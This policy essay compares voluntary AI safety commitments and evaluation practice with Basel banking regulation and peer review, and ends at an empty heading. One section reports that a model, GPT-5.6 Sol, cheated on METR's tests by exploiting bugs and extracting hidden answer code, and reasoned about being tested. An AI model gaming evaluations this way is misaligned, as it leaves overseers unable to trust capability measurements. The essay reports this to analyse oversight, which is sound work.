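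The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies.

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run the model. Eleven companies scored zero, and none of the other five met all three indicators. The paper gives the average as both 17 percent and 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure is possible given these scores.

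The researchers counted only what companies disclosed, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. A score of zero therefore means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, and the company may still have kept its promise. Some high scores also overstate what companies did. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92 percent, partly because half the companies made no such models and passed automatically.

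Compliance varied across the indicators much as Downs and colleagues would predict. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the American AI institute. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments or required companies to report on them.

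A second study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), examined the promises themselves. It scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

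These scores don't measure conduct, because a company may do more or less than it promises, but they do show how little some companies would have to do to keep their word. Many reserved discretion over the most important steps, writing that they "may consider" a pause, for example, and didn't make clear who would decide. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues allow that the low scores may be natural in such a young field, and a criterion borrowed from nuclear power may not always suit software. Even so, outsiders would often have little to check a company's compliance against.

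### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, included one of the clearest promises in the industry, which was to pause the development of more capable models if the company's safeguards were not adequate for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

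The company argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace, which might make the world less safe. Bank regulators have made a similar argument. The EU and Britain delayed their market-risk rules because they did not want to move before their rivals.

The European Commission needed legal authority for its delay, and the Parliament and Council could object, whereas Anthropic needed nobody's permission to change its policy. The Basel text also stayed the same, so other members can still compare the EU's rules with it and grade the difference. Anthropic changed the text that outsiders had been using to judge it, so a reader who compares the company's conduct only with the current policy will find no breach.

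It is unclear whether the revision broke the Seoul commitments. Anthropic had promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, and the commitments contain no exception for companies with close competitors. But signatories may change their approach if they publicly explain why, which Anthropic did. In banking, a review team from other member jurisdictions would give an opinion on a question like this, but the Seoul commitments have no such review.

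The policy did affect Anthropic's conduct while the pledge was in force. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached one of the policy's thresholds. This cost less than a pause would have, because Anthropic could still sell the model. The company withdrew its promise to pause as competition grew, so there is no example of it keeping that promise at great commercial cost.

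METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy, five of them from 2026. Frequent revision can be reasonable, because tests and safeguards go out of date quickly, and a company that could never revise its promises would probably make vaguer ones. But it is hard to tell whether a revision updates a commitment or weakens it. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and recommended that companies publish change logs. They also noted that several companies measure risk relative to what competitors have already released. If each company may relax its safeguards when another does, all of them can end up with weaker safeguards without breaking their policies.

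### The White House Accord and the Paris Declaration

Two further sets of promises followed in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

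Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
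- An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and oversees the repairs.

Banks have similar arrangements, and the accord addresses some of the areas where Stelling and colleagues gave their lowest scores. It could be a real improvement if the companies carry it out. But a bank's supervisor can also read the auditor's findings and act on them, whereas under the accord the findings go to the company's own board. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, and they left standards to later meetings among the companies. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, but the accord creates no legal duty that this person could enforce.

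The Paris Declaration of 9 November has more signatories and covers more subjects. It contains three main commitments, which the Dutch government published in full.

Governments, researchers and developers all promised to establish a common framework for evaluation and risk management, but they named no one to write it and set no deadline.

The second concerns responsibility. Developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also committed to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never allowed an outside evaluation could argue that refusing one is consistent with its existing practice. The promise to include mechanisms for shutting models down has fewer qualifications, and it covers training and internal use as well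 as public release. However, the developers did not say when they would use these mechanisms.

The third is to share information and warnings. Governments committed to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories only recognised the value of better reporting on serious incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation on them would help.

Press coverage omitted some of these qualifications. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported that developers had committed to enable evaluation by independent experts and that governments had committed to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm. In the declaration, the developers' commitment has the conditions quoted above, and governments only "recognize the need" for legal clarity.

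One passage resembles the Basel chain. The signatories promised strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. This adds a public promise to a legal duty if an authority has set demanding standards, but the company has nothing to comply with if none has.

The Dutch government published the latest official list of signatories on 10 November 2026. It has nine states and nine companies. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Several of these companies are not frontier developers. Synthesia, for example, makes video avatars, and Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

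Google and Meta did not sign the Paris text, but they had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so they accept some voluntary commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both, while Microsoft signed only the Paris text. No Chinese company signed either, although Zhipu AI had signed commitments at Seoul. A large bank cannot choose among capital standards in this way, because its home jurisdiction decides which rules apply to it.

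### When promises become law

Defenders of company promises can reply that this comparison is unfair. A company can act as soon as it signs, whereas parts of the 2017 Basel package are still not in force in some of the largest markets. Promises can also outlast a government. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that the commitments companies had made to the White House remained in place. Legislators can also later turn a promise into law, using what companies have shown to be feasible.

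Something like this has happened in the EU. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, completed in July 2025. The Code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Companies invented such frameworks, and the Seoul signatories spread them. But the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks did not come from Seoul, since EU governments gave the Act final approval on the same day that the companies made their promises.

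The Code supplies much of what the Seoul commitments lacked. Signatories must send the AI Office each new version of their framework, with a record of what changed and why. Mistral AI, which had published no framework under the Seoul commitments by December 2025, signed the Code and so must give the regulator one for any model above the Act's threshold. Meta refused to sign, but it is still subject to the Act and must show that it complies in another way. Companies that ignore the Act risk fines and, in serious cases, losing access to the European market. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026, so it is too early to tell how firmly it will do so.

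The EU has a supervisor and binding rules, but no international standard obliges other states to do the same. The Seoul and Paris texts are international but have no supervisor. The Basel system has both an international standard and supervisors, and those who agree on a text in Basel know that their colleagues abroad are supposed to write it into their own rules too.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

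California has made companies' promises enforceable but lets the companies decide most of what they promise. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification, and it has some reason to promise less because it can be fined for breaking its promises. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after the law took effect. The company had written a separate document to comply with the law, so the pledge was probably never enforceable in California. To prevent companies from dropping such pledges, legislators would have to write the duty to pause into the law.

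## Capital ratios and AI evaluations as measures of compliance

Legislators who want to write a duty to pause into law have to specify when it applies. Bank regulators have a simple test for whether a bank breaks the rule, which is whether its capital ratio is below the minimum. If the Basel Committee had asked for "adequate" capital, every supervisor could have claimed that its own banks had enough. Because the Committee set a minimum of 8 percent in 1988, an investor in Tokyo or a regulator in Ottawa can check whether a German bank's published ratio meets the standard.

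Capital ratios are especially useful for soft law because other regulators and investors can put pressure on a country only if they can tell that its banks fall short. They also have to believe the ratios, which banks can partly control.

### How a ratio can rise without new capital

Suppose a bank has assets of 200 million euros and capital of 9.5 million. It first uses standard risk weights set by its supervisor. It then gets permission to use its own model for company loans, and the model gives them a lower weight.

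| Asset | Amount (€ million) | Standard weight | Risk-weighted amount | Weight with the bank's model | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 40 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 100 | 35% | 35 | 35% | 35 |
| Company loans | 60 | 100% | 60 | 60% | 36 |
| Total | 200 | | 95 | | 71 |

With the standard weights, the capital ratio is 9.5 divided by 95, or 10 percent. With the bank's model it is 9.5 divided by 71, or 13.4 percent, although the bank's loans and capital are the same. The bank may be right that its borrowers are safer than average, which is why regulators allow such models. But a lower weight also saves the bank money, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) acknowledges that banks have an incentive to minimise the weights they calculate.

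The Committee's first repair was the leverage ratio, which divides a bank's best-quality capital by its total exposures, without risk weights, and must be at least 3 percent. If all of this bank's capital counts, its leverage ratio is 4.75 percent with or without the model. The model cuts the bank's minimum capital under the 8 percent risk-weighted requirement from 7.6 million to about 5.7 million, but the leverage ratio still requires 6 million. Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements* notes that the leverage ratio has the drawback of ignoring differences in risk. A bank near the limit therefore has a reason to swap safe assets for riskier ones that earn more.

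The second repair was the output floor of the 2017 package. This bank's floor is 72.5 percent of 95 million, or 68.9 million. The model's result of 71 million is above the floor, so the bank can keep reporting 13.4 percent. If its model cut the company weight to 50 percent, risk-weighted assets would fall to 65 million, but the bank would have to use 68.9 million and could report no more than 13.8 percent. The floor therefore limits how much a bank can gain from its model but still allows a considerable gain.

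### How far banks' risk weights differed

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision had investigated the problem before it agreed on the floor. Its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) compared 67 banks and found that their average risk weights for credit ranged from 11 percent to 62 percent. Up to three quarters of the variation came from differences in what the banks owned. That part is harmless, since a bank that holds mostly government bonds should have a lower average than one that lends mostly to companies.

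To isolate the rest, the Committee asked 32 large banking groups to assess the same set of governments, banks and companies as borrowers. It then estimated how much the differences in their assessments would change a capital ratio of 10 percent. For 22 of the groups, the change would be no more than one percentage point, but for a few outliers it could be as much as two points in either direction.

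The banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk but disagreed about how risky each one was, possibly because such borrowers seldom default, which leaves little data for estimates. The Committee could not say which banks were right because nobody knows the true risk. It also noted that two banks can report the same figure and both be wrong.

Even so, a capital ratio that is usually accurate to within a percentage point is useful. Supervisors can calibrate it against past bank failures, but AI evaluators have no comparable record for this.

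### Possible numbers for AI

A capital ratio compares a protection (capital) with a danger (risky assets). AI tests can roughly measure both the harm a model could help someone do and how well its safeguards hold. But evaluators have no agreed way to combine these measures into one figure with a minimum that every developer must meet, although several partial substitutes exist.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10^26. The developer has the figure in its records, a cloud provider could often confirm it, and outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of training. It is probably the hardest of these measures to fake, much as total assets are harder to fake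 than risk weights. But a company can get a capable model with less training compute by training it on a larger model's outputs, or by having it do more computation when it answers. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. Compute only helps regulators decide which models to examine, because it doesn't measure a developer's safeguards.

Security levels describe the most capable attackers a developer could stop from stealing its model weights. RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five levels in 2024, ranging from defence against amateurs to defence against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Company staff, hired auditors or a government team posing as attackers can test the defences, but the public cannot verify the results. A company can overstate its level by counting only its best-defended systems, and the level becomes outdated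 when attackers get better tools.

An incident count measures harm or near misses that have already occurred. Regulators can compare a company's reports with those of victims and the press. However, a company that barely monitors its models will find few incidents, and a widely used model will probably have more incidents than a less used one that is more dangerous per user. The count would also come too late to prevent a single catastrophic accident.

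The thresholds in companies' safety frameworks are often capability thresholds, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. The developer normally decides whether a model has crossed one, and outsiders can check only if they have access to the model. Companies define their thresholds differently, so a model below one company's threshold may not be below another's. A threshold also becomes hard to apply once models do well on all the available tests. A company that is unsure can treat the model as having crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, but that gives outsiders no figure to compare.

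Decisions about thresholds rest largely on evaluation scores, which are the nearest thing AI has to a capital ratio. Anyone with the test and access to the model can repeat the measurement. Developers usually want high scores and can inflate them, even by accident, by letting test questions into the training data, which is known as contamination. Under a safety rule, they would often want low scores on dangerous skills and could get them by prompting the model badly. A test also becomes saturated when all the leading models score near the top, and it can then no longer be used to tell them apart.

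### The Network's joint tests

A score can serve as an international standard only if different evaluators get roughly the same result from the same model. The Network's members have tested whether their evaluators do in three exercises that resemble the Basel Committee's test of 32 banks.

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the Network was then called, reported the results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the members already thought was probably saturated. Singapore first got 89.9 percent, the British institute 94.8 and the American institute 96.4. The teams shared their code and transcripts and found that they had extracted the model's answers in different ways and set different limits on how much text it could produce. After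 corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2.

British, Singaporean and American teams ran the same model on SQuAD2.0, a reading test, and got different scores because they prompted it differently, though none of them made an error. The test includes questions that the passage does not answer, so it shows whether a model makes things up. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no worked examples, and it scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples, and it scored 77.5. The American team wrote more detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, and it scored 82.7. If a rule had required a score of 80, the same model would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore.

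For the second exercise, members translated questions about risks such as privacy and crime into ten languages and put them to two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Another AI model graded the answers. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the automatic grades looked fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers found errors in them, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Reviewers could also reasonably disagree about an answer within a single language. For a separate set of hacking tests, the members agreed on their prompts in advance, which avoided some of the confusion of the first exercise.

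The third exercise tested agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages, and Britain led those on hacking. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers about 23 and 28 percent of the time. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the reviewers. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the real disagreement may be larger, because the reviewers could consult the judges' verdicts.

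The definition of a pass also affected the results. In some everyday tasks with a hidden risk, an agent failed if it leaked a password or if it could not operate the tools, so a clumsy agent could get a poor safety score without doing anything dangerous. In the hacking tests, by contrast, agents met faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so a regulator relying on the scores might have underestimated what the models could do.

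The members did not identify the models in the third exercise, and the United States was not among the listed participants. Anonymous results can improve everyone's methods, but unlike a capital ratio, which a bank publishes under its own name, they put no pressure on a particular developer.

### Agreed practice in 2026

The members have since written down some of these lessons. CAISI (2026), the American institute, said that the Network's February 2026 consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work, including draft guidance on automated tests. The Network then drew heavily on that guidance for its first full practice document, completed in July.

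NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to check tests for saturation and contamination and to record each change they make to their method. Under its guidance, evaluators should always score answers the same way, but they may prompt models differently if they want to know the best each model can do. That is sensible, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, but it also means that two careful evaluators can follow the document and still report different scores for the same model.

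The document covers only automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, how likely a model is to misbehave, and whether a model makes people more able to do harm. Safety thresholds often depend on these subjects. The members also left out the interpretation of results, although they had promised shared approaches to it in their November 2024 mission statement (Jackson, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, 2024). They plan to give particular attention to agents next (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

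Members have also published papers on the open questions. The Canadian institute's paper, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends margins of error for almost every score. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its score on similar questions would probably lie between 74 and 89 percent, so it may be no worse than a model that answers 87 correctly. By contrast, a bank with a capital ratio of 7.9 percent is plainly below the 8 percent minimum.

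The Canadian institute also wants evaluators to keep part of each test secret so that developers cannot train on it. This makes the score more trustworthy but harder for outsiders to reproduce, and there is no obvious way to have both. NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, still lists how to detect overlap between tests and training data as an open question.

Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* argues that tests must fit the setting in which people will use a system, and questions whether one score could suit every use of a model. A bank's capital can absorb losses from any of its loans, but a safeguard that works in a customer-service chatbot may do nothing for an agent with access to a company's files.

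### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how difficult it can be to base a rule on a score. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to complete tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It defined cheating as trying to improve a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

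The time horizon depended on what METR did with those attempts:

- If they count as failures, which is METR's normal practice, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards them, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If they count as successes, it is over 270 hours, far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

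METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The lowest would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest is equivalent to nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

Each choice has some merit. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work, so its attempt seems to count as a failure. But a regulator who worries about models escaping their controls might care most about the ability to break the test. Discarding the attempts avoids the argument, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. By comparison, differences in how banks assessed identical borrowers changed their capital ratios by at most about a fifth. Unlike the banks, METR had no financial reason to prefer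 a low figure.

METR still reached a conclusion, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, the highest in the company's framework. The conclusion may well be right, but an outsider cannot check such an expert judgement by comparing two numbers.

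METR also saw the model reasoning about the test environment. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, whereas a mortgage's risk does not change when a supervisor examines it. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

### Duties that outsiders can check now

AI therefore has a common measure of compliance for only some commitments. Nobody can yet verify that a model's risk stays below a tolerable level the way a supervisor verifies a capital ratio. But outsiders can check compliance with some narrower duties without a safety score. States could agree to impose these duties, and reviewers from other countries could then compare each state's rules with the agreed text.

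Publication is the easiest duty to check, as METR's tallies after the Seoul summit showed. Governments could extend the duty to publish safety frameworks to cover evaluation results, along with their settings, margin of error and a list of changes since the last version. The Paris signatories' planned repository could host them.

In 2013, after bank regulators found that capital ratios were unreliable, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision suggested that banks publish more detail about their assets and risk estimates, in standard templates, so that investors could better understand why the ratios differed. A duty to disclose is weak on its own, because a company can meet it by publishing an almost empty document on time. A rule that lists the required contents makes this harder.

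Outside access can also be verified, because the evaluator can confirm what it received. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reported that OpenAI had given it the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and information about internal incidents. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, and it thinks companies may reasonably check reports for trade secrets. But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

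A useful duty would therefore specify which versions evaluators can test, how long they have, and what they may publish. Without such terms, much depends on the company. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) writes that the right mix of outside assessments depends on factors such as how close a model is to a capability threshold and how much in-house expertise the company has. These factors are reasonable, but the company usually weighs them itself.

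Authorities can partly check whether companies report incidents. SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. If a victim, an employee or a journalist reveals an incident, the authority can check whether the company reported it in time. It cannot do this for incidents that stay secret, so whistleblower protection and outside access make the duty easier to enforce. Authorities should avoid ranking companies by the number of incidents they report, because a company could improve its position by monitoring its models less.

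## Shared expertise and peer review

Even a duty that is easy to check needs someone to check it. In banking, officials from other countries do much of this work, and two conditions may help them do it well. One is shared expertise, meaning that the officials have similar training, hold similar beliefs about why banks fail, and trust one another. The other is peer review by fellow members.

Shared expertise and peer review can each exist without the other. Colleagues who trust one another may never review each other's work, while nuclear inspectors routinely examine governments they distrust. This distinction matters for AI because the institutes have some shared expertise but no peer review.

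### Did shared expertise produce the 1988 accord?

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas gave what became the standard account of how experts bring about international cooperation. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project they want governments to adopt.

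Politicians who face an unfamiliar problem ask experts what to do. If the experts in different countries belong to the same community, they give similar advice, and governments can adopt similar policies without being forced to. Haas thought this happened with ozone, where atmospheric scientists and officials in several countries pressed for controls on the chemicals that destroy it.

Ethan Kapstein, writing in the same journal issue, doubted that such a community explained the 1988 capital accord, even though central bankers look like one. The supervisors agreed that many banks had too little capital, but not on how much was enough or even what counted as capital. Japanese regulators, for example, wanted their banks to count unrealised gains on shares, while German regulators preferred a much narrower definition.

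Kapstein gave more credit to American and British power. In January 1987 the two countries' regulators announced a joint capital standard, and other governments had reason to fear that staying out would cut their banks off from New York and London. If he is right, the accord is weak evidence that shared expertise makes states comply. Expertise probably still helped the officials turn a political bargain into a formula they could all apply.

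### How much the AI institutes have in common

The AI institutes have some of what Haas described. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running evaluations. The institutes have also run joint tests, and their staff meet fairly often.

In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) points out that AI safety institutes combine in-house technical expertise with the standing of a government body. This is an advantage on Haas's account, because he thought experts had the most influence once they held government posts.

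Staff exchanges are harder to find. Britain and Canada promised in May 2024 to make secondments easier, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*. When they renewed the partnership in October 2026, they were still only "exploring staff exchanges" (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). That wording suggests that few people have moved, though exchanges may have happened without an announcement. Britain's May 2026 agreement with Australia also allows for exchanges without promising any, according to the British technology department (DSIT) in *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

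The institutes are also very young. Australia was a founding member of the Network in 2024, but its government planned to set up its own institute only in the first half of 2026.

Staff and remits have changed quickly, too. The American institute's founding director left in February 2025, soon after a change of president, and the government renamed the institute four months later. By contrast, Peter Cooke of the Bank of England chaired the Basel Committee from 1977 to 1988, long enough to see the capital accord completed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the British institute has attracted talented people but may have difficulty keeping them because it pays less than private companies.

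Disagreement about the risks is probably the bigger problem. Bank supervisors roughly agree on why banks fail, but AI researchers disagree about whether the worst dangers are real. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Evaluators at the institutes may agree more than the field as a whole, but their governments have given them different priorities. Britain, for example, renamed its institute in 2025 to stress crime and national security.

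The institutes come closest to meeting Haas's criteria on the question of what counts as sound evidence about a model. They do not agree on which dangers are most pressing or what governments should require of developers. AI therefore has some shared expertise, mostly about methods.

More agreement would not always be an improvement, because experts can share a mistake. In 2006 the IMF reported growing recognition that banks had made the financial system more resilient by passing credit risk on to other investors. Many regulators agreed. From 2007 it became clear that banks had kept much of the risk, and that few people knew who held the rest. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns of a research "monoculture" if AI institutes avoid all duplication. If every institute adopted the same faulty test, they would all get the same wrong result and might mistake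 their agreement for confirmation.

### How the Basel Committee reviews a member

Peer review gives officials a reason to look for mistakes even in the work of colleagues they trust. The Basel Committee calls its version the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme. Under the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025), a review takes about a year:

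1. The jurisdiction compares its own rules with the Basel text and hands over the results, with translations if necessary.
2. The Committee's Secretary General chooses a team leader, usually a senior official from another member. The secretariat picks the other assessors, typically six for the 2017 package, who must be independent of the jurisdiction.
3. Two assessors examine each area. One flags every national rule that is not clearly compliant, and the other removes differences that are only a matter of wording. They discuss what is left with the authorities, and they may also meet banks without national officials in the room.
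4. The team estimates how much the deviations change the capital ratios of a sample of banks. It uses its judgement where it cannot calculate the effect, and then proposes grades.
5. A separate review team of three or four people checks that the grades are proportionate.
6. The Committee approves the report by consensus. The jurisdiction can comment but takes no part in the decision. If members still disagree, the minority view goes in a footnote.
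7. The Committee publishes the report together with the jurisdiction's reply.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision uses four grades, both for each component of the rules and for the whole. A jurisdiction is compliant if its deviations have no impact on financial stability or on fair competition between international banks. It is largely compliant if the impact is limited, partially non-compliant if it is significant, and non-compliant if it is severe or if the jurisdiction has not adopted the standard. Before October 2025 the Committee called the third grade "materially non-compliant".

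The overall grade should normally be no more than one step above the lowest component grade. A jurisdiction cannot make up for a weak rule by being stricter than Basel elsewhere.

Rule changes count towards the grade if the jurisdiction makes them before an agreed cut-off date. This gives the authorities a reason to fix problems during the review, as China and Brazil both did in 2013.

However, the assessors mainly compare texts. They do not check whether banks follow the rules or supervisors enforce them, so even the best grade shows only formal adoption.

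The next reviews could be awkward for the largest members. The Committee will treat a member as non-compliant, at least for now, if it has not published all its final rules on risk-weighted assets by 1 January 2028. The United States may meet that deadline and still do badly, because the output floor is one of the eight components that assessors will grade. If they found the floor non-compliant, the overall grade could normally be no better than partially non-compliant. American officials could reply that the floor matters little in a country that bars its largest banks from using their own models for ordinary lending. The EU's planned relief on market risk would still be in force at the deadline, and the assessors should count it as a deviation.

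### The EU's poor grade in 2014

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) rated the EU materially non-compliant overall. A Canadian official led the review team, which included experts from Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland and the United States. They graded eight of 14 components compliant, four largely compliant, one materially non-compliant and one non-compliant. Because the other jurisdictions reviewed up to then had done better, the Brussels think tank Bruegel titled its commentary *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*.

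The worst component was counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other party to a contract fails to pay. A derivative loses value for a bank when the other party's creditworthiness falls, and Basel III required banks to hold capital against such losses. The EU had exempted derivatives with several kinds of customer from this requirement.

The EU had also let banks permanently leave many government bonds out of their internal models. The standard formula often gave these bonds a risk weight of zero, while a model would usually have produced a small positive one. For loans to small and medium-sized businesses, the EU multiplied the capital requirement by 0.7619, a cut of about 24%.

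In their reply, EU officials praised the assessors' rigour but disputed several findings. For instance, they objected that the assessors had relied partly on a clarification the Committee published only after agreeing on the standard. They accepted that the derivatives exemptions deviated from Basel III, but thought new legislation would be hard to justify while the Committee was revising that requirement.

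The EU dealt with several of the assessors' initial findings during the review but did much less about the serious ones. The rating agency Fitch had pointed out that fixing all of the serious ones would mean amending the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation (The Global Treasurer, *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch*, 2014). When legislators amended it in 2019, they kept the discount for small-business loans and extended it to larger ones. They left the derivatives exemptions in place in both that revision and the next one, in 2024.

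The review had some value because it made the EU's deviations public, estimated their effect and got officials to explain them. But legislators evidently cared more about cheap credit for small firms than about a better grade. Most major European banks also held far more capital than the Basel minimum, so the grade did not mean they were about to fail. Peer review seems to work better on problems that officials can fix themselves than on deviations that a legislature wanted.

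### FSB reviews and IMF assessments

FSB members have also committed to peer reviews. In a thematic review, officials compare how all members have handled one subject, such as bankers' pay, the topic of the first review in 2010. In a country review, they examine one member, often to see whether it has acted on earlier IMF recommendations. Officials from other members draft the report, and the FSB publishes it with recommendations but no overall grade.

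The IMF has assessed countries' financial sectors since 1999, together with the World Bank in developing countries. The assessors are staff and hired experts, so this is not peer review in the strict sense. When they assess a country against the Core Principles, they consider how supervisors behave in practice, which the Basel assessors do not. They give grades on a four-point scale similar to the Basel one.

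The IMF did not assess the stability of the US financial sector until 2010, after the financial crisis. That year it also made regular stability assessments mandatory for countries with the most important financial sectors, as part of the surveillance that members accept under its founding treaty. Some of the monitoring behind financial soft law therefore rests on a treaty, and AI has no equivalent.

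### What AI has so far

The Network's members compare methods but do not grade one another's work. The closest thing to a regular reporting duty in AI comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima AI Process. Since February 2025 developers have been able to report to the OECD on how they apply the code.

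Companies and other AI developers answer a questionnaire about matters such as how they identify risks, protect their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers without verifying them. Twenty organisations had taken part by the autumn of 2025. The process resembles the self-assessment at the start of a Basel review, but it lacks the later steps, and developers do the reporting instead of governments.

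| Procedure | Who reports | Who examines the reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel programme | Authorities of one jurisdiction | Officials from other members | Published report with grades |
| FSB peer review | Authorities of one member or of all | Officials from other members | Published recommendations, no overall grade |
| IMF assessment | Authorities of one country | IMF staff and hired experts, sometimes with the World Bank | Usually a published report, with grades if it covers the Core Principles |
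| The Network | Institutes, on their methods and joint tests | Other institutes | Shared guidance, no grades |
| OECD reporting framework | Developers | Anyone who reads the OECD's website | Published answers, no grades |

Readers of the OECD reports can compare companies, and a journalist or rival may notice a false answer, but no official has the job of looking for one. AI has no equivalent of the peer review that bank supervisors practise.

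### What a first review could examine

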